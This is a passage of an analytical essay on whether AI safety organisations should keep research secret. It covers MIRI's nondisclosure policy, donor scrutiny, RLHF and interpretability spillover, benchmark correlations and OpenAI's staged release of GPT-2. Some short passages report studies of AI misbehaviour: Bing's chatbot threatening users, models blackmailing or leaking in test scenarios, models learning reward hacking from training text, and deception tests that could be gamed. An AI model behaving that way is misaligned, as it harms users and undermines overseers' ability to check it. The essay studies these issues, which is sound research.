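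The policy soon disrupted MIRI's public forecasts of its own progress, a drawback that was not on the list. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's mathematical research on the foundations of agency, had predicted how much progress it would make in five areas during 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI (2019) compared his predictions with the published work, which fell short in three areas and matched them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose the following year. Public forecasts are an easy way for an organisation to notice when it is too optimistic, and MIRI gave them up just as outsiders were losing their other ways of checking its progress.

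### The project's failure

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed, though he still had some hope in the theory. MIRI had also been moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some of the project's staff left, others tried to rescue parts of it, and the rest moved on to different experiments.

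MIRI did release other research that year, including work on Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them. Infra-Bayesianism models reasoning in cases where the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Its update described the failed project in a sentence or two and gave no technical account of what had gone wrong.

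In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and only wanted to make progress on the technical problem. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication before research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for such an agreement in a 2025 book for general readers. A campaign to persuade governments depends on publishing arguments, so most of MIRI's 2018 reasons for nondisclosure no longer apply to its main work.

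### Whether secrecy contributed to the failure

The failure is mainly evidence about the research rather than the secrecy. Replacing gradient descent is an extremely ambitious goal, so a fully open project could easily have failed too, and nobody ran one for comparison. The failure also does not show that Soares was wrong about spillover, because an approach that does not lead to safe AI might still contain an idea that makes AI more capable.

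Soares had predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research, even after allowing for its costs, but slow progress was one of his reasons for giving up on the project two years later. This counts somewhat against his prediction, although the work might have gone even more slowly in public. If the policy did speed up the research, the effect was too small to save the project.

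Outside critics might have helped with two of the three causes Soares considered, by noticing a flaw in the theory or a mistake in how MIRI was testing it. It's hard to know how many would have tried. MIRI's open work had attracted only a few serious readers, and some of them already doubted the approach.

Secrecy also does harm after the project ends, because another team with the same idea can't find out from MIRI's publications which versions of it don't work. The argument about unfinished ideas is weakest here, since a clear account of a failure is useful even if the ideas were never finished. Writing one takes time, and parts of it might be hazardous. But the 2018 policy expressly allowed for sharing findings with selected safety groups, which would be less hazardous than publishing a paper and require much less polish.

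### The donors' problem

Soares had predicted that donors would find MIRI harder to assess. In 2018, a donor who published an annual comparison of AI safety organisations for other donors found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". The donor accepted that secret research might be necessary, and that if so, no obvious organisation was much better suited to it than MIRI. The donor also argued that refusing to fund secret research would give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous findings for money.

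In the 2019 edition the donor still thought that nobody should give money to an organisation just because it says it is doing good. An organisation might also keep quiet because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, but talented and reclusive teams have often wasted years on pointless work. After giving to MIRI for many years, the donor stopped, citing mainly the lack of disclosure and secondarily MIRI's large budget.

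A commenter who still favoured supporting MIRI replied that little had changed, because hardly anyone had checked its work when it was public. This commenter had found most of the technical papers confusing anyway, and trusted MIRI because its leaders had reasoned well about the risks of AI before others took those risks seriously. By the commenter's account, MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, before the policy existed, which makes it less likely that MIRI invented a need for secrecy to hide a lack of results. MIRI had also admitted to slow progress in 2019, which an organisation trying to fool its donors would probably not have done.

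Another reader pointed out that at least one outside check had mattered, since Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, had increased its support after an expert reviewed the logical induction paper. The first commenter agreed, and for that reason wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results. A researcher whom MIRI funded instead suggested judging an organisation by its public output and treating its private work much like a charity's overheads. Donors could work with that rule, but MIRI would have done badly under it once most of its spending went on research it did not publish.

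In hindsight the donor was right to be cautious, though the worst suspicions look unfounded, since MIRI had a real project and voluntarily reported its failure. But donors learned of the failure only because MIRI recognised it and chose to tell them, and MIRI would not have reported a failure if it had been fooling itself.

### How Open Philanthropy justified its grants

Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to judge even when MIRI published it. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about the research agenda, and the next year it gave $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the larger grant mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. On balance, the views of its other technical advisers left Open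 Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew after MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019 and increased that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, the largest grant MIRI had received. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists a smaller figure, $6,243,750, which matches the share from Open Philanthropy's main funders. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, and other funders covered his share. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant came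 to $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend.

Open Philanthropy justified the 2020 grant briefly, saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisers read materials from each organisation, discussed them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It admitted that it was not providing as much accountability, oversight and vetting as it would like.

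Neither explanation mentions an expert review of the secret research like the earlier review of logical induction. So the best technical evidence for funding MIRI was a paper it had published before the policy, and that evidence was aging as the grants grew. There were other reasons to support MIRI, such as its long record of thinking about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy deliberately made some bets that it expected to fail. Still, a small donor could easily have mistaken a grant of this size for a sign that someone had reviewed the secret research. Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations went deeper than they did.

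The donor who wrote the annual comparison had suggested in 2018 that major donors could read the secret work and tell smaller ones whether it was worth supporting. With this kind of confidential review, a single competent reader could have given smaller donors much of the assessment they lacked, without MIRI publishing anything.

MIRI did not suffer the loss of funding that Soares feared, at least in total. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. But Open Philanthropy provided about two thirds of the support that MIRI listed for 2020. An organisation can manage without public evidence of its progress if one rich funder is willing to trust it, so its survival is better evidence of the funder's trust than of the quality of its research.

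### Yudkowsky on closed projects

Soares was defending secrecy for a nonprofit that did theoretical research. In November 2017, a year before the policy, Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim, that any project building AGI must be able to keep its research closed. He made it in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes what he thought such a project would need. The text did not appear publicly until May 2022.

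The case for closure is similar to Bostrom's argument about the lead, and both hold only if the project would spend the extra time on safety.

Yudkowsky treats closure as one of six requirements, which also include trustworthy leadership, strong security, and a credible commitment to the common good. Closure would make a badly led project more dangerous, because fewer people could object. A lab that cites Yudkowsky to justify its secrecy should therefore give the public some evidence that it meets the other requirements. It can provide much of this evidence by publishing its goals and governance.

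Keeping a project closed may also be harder than it sounds. One reader of the text pointed out that even when a project has excellent security, its researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor or a new company of their own.

### Conjecture's policy

In 2022, Conjecture, a London alignment company, tried to turn this kind of caution into rules. It shared MIRI's worry, and assumed that some employees would come across ways to make AI more capable while studying how to make it safe.

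Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals, and private projects only with selected groups, such as the whole company or other organisations working on alignment. They may discuss public projects with anyone, but should use discretion. Staff who are unsure ask the project leader or an appointed "infohazard coordinator".

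The company explained the need for tiers by calculating how likely a group is to keep its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If each person is 95% reliable, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. The calculation simplifies by assuming that one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's, but it shows why even a company of trustworthy people should limit who knows what.

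Conjecture also lets people release part of a secret. Each secret has an access document, where those who know the secret can agree to list information that may be shared with a wider group. A lab could release part of a safety plan in the same way.

Conjecture was more specific than MIRI about who decides. To move a project from secret to private, all its members and the coordinator must agree. To make private information public, all the members must agree, and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consult must approve. These rules reverse the unilateralist's curse by letting whoever is most worried about publishing decide. That makes sense if a wrong release would be much worse than a wrong delay, but it also lets one anxious or self-interested member keep a harmless result private indefinitely.

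One reader of the policy complained that decisions by consensus would be too slow for an organisation that needs to move quickly. Another noticed that the rules cover in detail how to handle dangerous information but, apart from a list of five presumed hazards, leave staff to judge what counts as dangerous. The outsiders only see material that the members already want to publish, so they can stop a release but cannot find out that Conjecture is keeping something secret without a good reason.

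## RLHF and interpretability: does published safety research speed up capabilities?

MIRI kept its ideas private partly because it feared that publishing them would speed up AI capabilities, an effect nobody can observe while the ideas stay private. Other safety researchers published their ideas, and some of that work ended up in products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT.

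### From a safety project to ChatGPT

After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it often fails to do what a user asks. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

- People read pairs of answers that the model gave to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
- Developers train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict those preferences, so that it can score answers nobody has read.
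- They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano explained why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it on those judgements. He expected serious problems with this, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model might behave well only until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 weren't interested in these problems, because they thought collecting so much human judgement was impractical. Christiano wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing its deeper flaws.

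He and his colleagues published the first version in 2017, and an OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so in their view RLHF improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

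That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with a similar method. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### The charge against RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued against RLHF in the comments on Christiano's post. He said that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same work, since the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

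Christiano thought RLHF had contributed much less. In his view, OpenAI could have got a similar product by training the model to imitate good conversations. ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. People would eventually have noticed anyway.

Some evidence came from two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. An outside writer had guessed that Microsoft built it without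 RLHF, and Habryka inferred that a chatbot trained by imitation wasn't fit to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

### What would have happened anyway

Christiano argues more generally that spillover from safety research should be a small part of total progress. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on the same problem. The more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it.

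Safety research makes up a fairly small, though not tiny, share of published AI papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 as work on safety and reliability. The corporate share probably overstates how much of the companies' effort goes into safety, since they have commercial reasons to publish less of their capabilities research.

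One commenter objected to the argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because then Christiano's work brought no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner. RLHF brought forward both the useful product and the research on its flaws, so the question is which mattered more.

He also argued that delay would have created an "overhang". If developers avoided making models useful, people would underestimate them for longer, and progress would be more abrupt when they caught up. He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. This may be true of the hardest problems, but safety researchers have rarely needed the strongest models so far. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* found that only 6.5% of the 2023 safety papers it examined, and 1.9% of those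 from 2025, depended on frontier models.

Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and the race would draw in less careful companies. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. All these estimates are under four months, but they are guesses by people with strong views, and Christiano was judging his own work.

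These estimates are mostly about a product, ChatGPT, which would have alarmed Google even if OpenAI had never published a paper about RLHF. Publication did help other companies build similar assistants afterwards. If OpenAI had kept the method secret but still released ChatGPT, the secrecy would have slowed those companies for a while without preventing the race. Anyone who cites RLHF as an argument for secrecy needs to separate the effect of publishing a method from the effect of selling products built with it.

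RLHF is also a technical part of a safety approach, so the dispute over it has little bearing on whether a lab should publish its goals, governance or conditions for stopping.

### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious kind, they try to identify the steps of the network's computation. A researcher who could do this reliably might catch a model that was deceiving its developers. The same understanding might also show how to build a more capable model.

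In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways interpretability research could speed up capabilities. A researcher trying to make a network easier to understand might accidentally make it more capable, a finding might inspire someone else's design, or interpretability tools might help engineers test changes faster. They knew of no example of the first, but knew of two papers that were examples of the second.

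Hobbhahn and Chan found the case for publishing strong. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on one another's work, newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among friends, and researchers check their results more carefully when strangers will read them. But most readers of a machine learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment. And a few findings will have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

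They recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would show risky work to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities. They could post work between those extremes on a specialist alignment forum, whose readers are more likely to care about safety than the audience at a large conference.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought that researchers should mostly publish, and that choosing good projects mattered more than deciding what to release. He worried that secrecy would paralyse a young field. Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had been harmless only because it wasn't yet good. He argued that detecting deception properly might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand,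 and that anyone who knew that much could probably build a far better model.

If Bushnaq is right, interpretability's past record is weak evidence about its future risk. But another reader pointed out that the harm from secrecy also grows. Engineers improve software tools by using them and complaining about them, so a private tool may never become good enough to rely on. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant anyone could easily look inside their models.

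### A finding that fed into a model design

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), one of the papers Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, introduced H3, a component for language models. The paper is the clearest documented case of an interpretability finding influencing a design.

Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation these comparisons take. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length. But state space models were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

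They drew on work by interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who had found "induction heads" inside models that use attention. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, for example, and the word "Ada" appears again, the head helps the model predict "Lovelace". The Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

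Fu and colleagues tested a simple version of this skill. The model saw a sequence of symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. A small model using attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. They concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing distant parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both, and it also scored 100%.

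H3 also did better than older state space models on ordinary web text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older models and 20.6 for attention. A hybrid with two attention layers reached 19.6, and larger hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as a model that used only attention.

This is real spillover, but it's hard to say how much. Fu and colleagues also used a second test, associative recall, which they credit to an earlier paper, so they might have found the weakness without Anthropic's work. In a discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, Chan said that as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted in the strongest models. His reply is now somewhat out of date, because H3 later contributed to a design called Mamba, and companies including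 Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

Other analysis of how networks behave may have had a larger effect. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that studying oddities in attention has led to many fundamental improvements. One example is the "attention sink", where a model gives much of its attention to a word with little meaning. Much of this analysis was informal, and Potts counts it as interpretability though it looks different from most work in the field. On his broad definition, interpretability research often speeds up capabilities, but much of that effect comes from people who set out to improve models.

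In the same discussion of H3, a commenter argued that capabilities researchers would always get more out of interpretability, because there are more of them and their problem is easier. Another replied that this doesn't follow. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, whereas alignment researchers have so few workable methods that a new one could help them a lot.

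### Anthropic's publication policy

Anthropic published its work on induction heads as safety research, consistent with its stated policy. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress, but aims to share its safety research widely. It also said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

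Anthropic's policy treats spillover as a reason to withhold only capabilities research. The company would have commercial reasons to keep that research private anyway, so outsiders can't tell from the policy which motive decides a borderline case.

H3 shows that borderline cases matter, because the induction heads paper was published as safety research and still helped people who wanted more efficient models. Anthropic held back Claude, but this had a limited effect because OpenAI released ChatGPT within months.

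*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests dividing a project into parts instead of classifying it as a whole. It compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and reports of side effects but not how they make the drug. An AI developer could similarly publish the evidence for a safety claim and withhold some of the implementation. This wouldn't always work for interpretability, where the finding itself may help a competitor.

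### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If the label isn't reliable, perhaps researchers can measure how closely a kind of safety work is tied to capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They took the scores of several dozen language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For models trained to chat, this combination explained about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score.

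They then ranked the same models by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always did better on the safety test, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

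| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems on hard questions | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
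| Resisting tricks people use to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks studied were closely tied to capabilities. The result could also depend on the choice of metric. Among measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another only 20.1%.

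The results for human preference fit the charge against RLHF, since RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer. The study found that more capable models tend to score higher on some safety tests, but it didn't measure whether publishing safety research made any model more capable. A safety technique could improve a model's TruthfulQA score without helping anyone build a stronger model, and a low correlation between safety scores and capabilities doesn't show that a technique is safe to publish. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

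Their findings can still help with a publication decision. Safety and capability were separable on these tests, so a lab that wants to withhold a method for making models resist jailbreaks would need to explain how that particular method could speed up a competitor.

### Newer measurements

Later studies give reasons for caution about such correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models must identify unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did. Their ability to separate safe from unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly accepted had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, down from 0.85 for the first nine models tested.

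The team also found an apparent trade-off between accepting harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. A lab could therefore find support for many claims about safety and capability by choosing a small enough group of models.

Some evidence suggests that greater capability makes certain safety problems worse. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found preliminary evidence in several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. These findings make it more important to know how much safety research spills over into capabilities, but they don't measure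 that spillover either.

Researchers can't observe how fast capabilities research would have advanced without a particular safety publication. They would have to estimate the publication's effect by tracing citations, interviewing the people who built later models, or testing which published techniques those models needed. Until someone does this on a large scale, the H3 paper and the argument over ChatGPT are better evidence of spillover than any correlation between benchmarks.

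### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a lab would need to believe to justify withholding a result. This is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a lab has a result that would cut s months from the safety work of whoever builds the first dangerous system. Publishing it would also bring that system k months closer. The lab has a probability p of building the system first.

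If the lab publishes, the builder gets the benefit whoever it is, and everyone has k months less to prepare. The gain is s − k. If the lab withholds the result, the benefit arrives only if the lab builds first, so the expected gain is p × s. Publishing is better when

s − k > p × s, or s(1 − p) > k.

Let s be 6 and k be 2. Publishing gains 4 months. Withholding gains 3 months if the lab's chance of building first, p, is 50%, and 4.8 months if it is 80%. The two options are equal when p is 2/3, so the lab should publish if p is lower.

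Few labs in a competitive field could honestly claim a two-thirds chance of being first. With five equally matched labs, each has a 20% chance, and publishing is better as long as k is below 4.8 months. An organisation that isn't trying to build AGI has a p near zero, so unless it shares the result privately, it needs to believe that k is larger than s to justify withholding the result.

The formula assumes that a lab that withholds the result doesn't use it to make its own models more capable, but a company selling AI probably would. Withholding then gains only p × (s − k), and publishing is better whenever s is larger than k, unless the lab is certain to be first.

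If someone else might publish the same result in time, the choice matters less, but the threshold for p stays the same, because everyone would then know the result whether or not it was withheld. This changes if capabilities researchers would rediscover the part useful to them but nobody would rediscover the safety part. Withholding the result would then lose the safety benefit without preventing it from speeding up capabilities. Christiano's view of RLHF is close to this, since he thought commercial developers would have adopted it once it was profitable, but wanted research on its flaws to start earlier.

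The formula also leaves out considerations that favour secrecy. A careful lab that publishes might lose a lead it would have used to work on safety. A lab could also share a result privately with other labs' safety teams, which might provide most of s with a fraction of k.

Some months are also more valuable than others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for half as long to help with safety research. The loss from acceleration could then be more than k. The size of k also depends on timing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period in which AI systems improve until research goes ten times as fast with the same computing power. Research that takes two months at the start of that period would take about six days at the end.

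The main difficulty is that nobody knows s or k before publishing, and a lab is likely to estimate p in its own favor. Still, a lab that cites spillover should be able to give rough values and say which layers of its plan they apply to.

### When published safety research becomes training data

Published text can also affect AI systems directly, because developers train their models on text from the internet. A later system trained on a detailed account of how an AI system might deceive its makers could learn to behave that way.

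*Selective Generalization* gives two examples of the danger. Training a model on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, may make it more likely to cheat. And Anthropic reported in its 2025 documentation for Claude 4 that training on AI safety data had made the model less aligned.

The reward-hacking example comes from an experiment Anthropic researchers reported in early 2025. They trained models on invented documents, some of which described Claude as prone to reward hacking. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, yet the models became more likely to cheat. Further training with developers' usual methods removed the most serious effects.

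In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

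So the hazard is real, at least for small models and large quantities of text, but it isn't a strong reason to withhold a safety plan, because a few dozen pages would add very little to what people have already written about dangerous AI. The concern applies better to large collections of transcripts in which a model misbehaves. Researchers can mark these files so that developers can filter them out, though the filters won't catch every copy or summary. Developers can also add documents about good behaviour, but *Selective Generalization* found that simply mixing alignment data into training wasn't enough to prevent unwanted changes.

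Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that if researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their models to pass those tests, and the models could still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to check. They suggested keeping some tests private. Details of how a lab monitors its models may deserve similar protection.

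## OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-6: safety and competition as joint reasons for secrecy

OpenAI published its early research on RLHF, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it would not disclose the model's size or training methods, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive matters more to a lab. OpenAI's case is easier to judge than most because the company has explained its publishing decisions several times since 2016, and its explanations have changed.

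### Early plans to become less open

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders soon expected to share less of their work. On 2 January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

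Sutskever's reason was safety. He argued that if AI can improve very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe one. This resembles Bostrom's argument about the lead. Sutskever made his argument years before OpenAI had a product to protect, so OpenAI did not invent it later as a cover for commercial secrecy.

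He also had a self-interested reason for openness. UPI (2024) reported that he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The main text of OpenAI's 2024 post cut the quotation off just before this remark. Researchers who joined in 2016 because OpenAI published its work would probably have wanted to know that its founders expected it to stop doing so.

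OpenAI made a similar forecast publicly two years later, in its 2018 Charter. The Charter said that OpenAI published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less. That November, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on the forecast. Clark welcomed MIRI's new policy partly because other labs could learn from its consequences.

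The Charter also says that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Publishing this promise gave competitors no technical help. But OpenAI could keep the promise only if it knew how close the other project was and how carefully it was working, which is hard to know if the other project keeps both secret.

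### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast with GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and quoted the forecast to explain why.

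It then released larger versions in stages, so that people could study each one before the next came out:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion, the full model

(OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

Meanwhile OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of people in one group they surveyed considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions, from smallest to largest, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.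 A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instance of anyone doing it, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. This evidence is limited because a successful forger would try not to be noticed, and because only a few organisations had the strongest versions for most of the nine months.

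In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt. The mild outcome shows that a lab can sincerely overestimate a danger. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI did so with GPT-2 because it eventually released the model and its findings. The outcome doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to check first, since it could end a delay at any time but could never take back a release.

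Some critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity, and outside researchers could not fully verify its results without the model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release does also advertise it. But that incentive doesn't prove Chollet right, and nine months of outside studies of misuse would have been more work than a publicity stunt needed.

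### Whether the delay held

OpenAI had admitted at the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Some cooperated. Hugging Face decided not to release the large model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its own model, Grover, for several months.

Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. Joliot-Curie had similarly ended Szilard's secrecy scheme eighty years earlier by publishing. The students needed far less money than a nuclear laboratory, so a voluntary agreement on models of this size depended on the cooperation of very many people.

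A staged release can also end with a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first let people use only on its own computers. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

During the GPT-2 dispute, both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the field's term for this practice. Its critics answered that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders needed the knowledge. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later said that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason to publish.

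Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments apply to AI. They argue that publication does little for attackers who would get the knowledge anyway or could not use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves.

They then say that publication helps defenders if the defenders didn't already know about the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists and is easy to spread.

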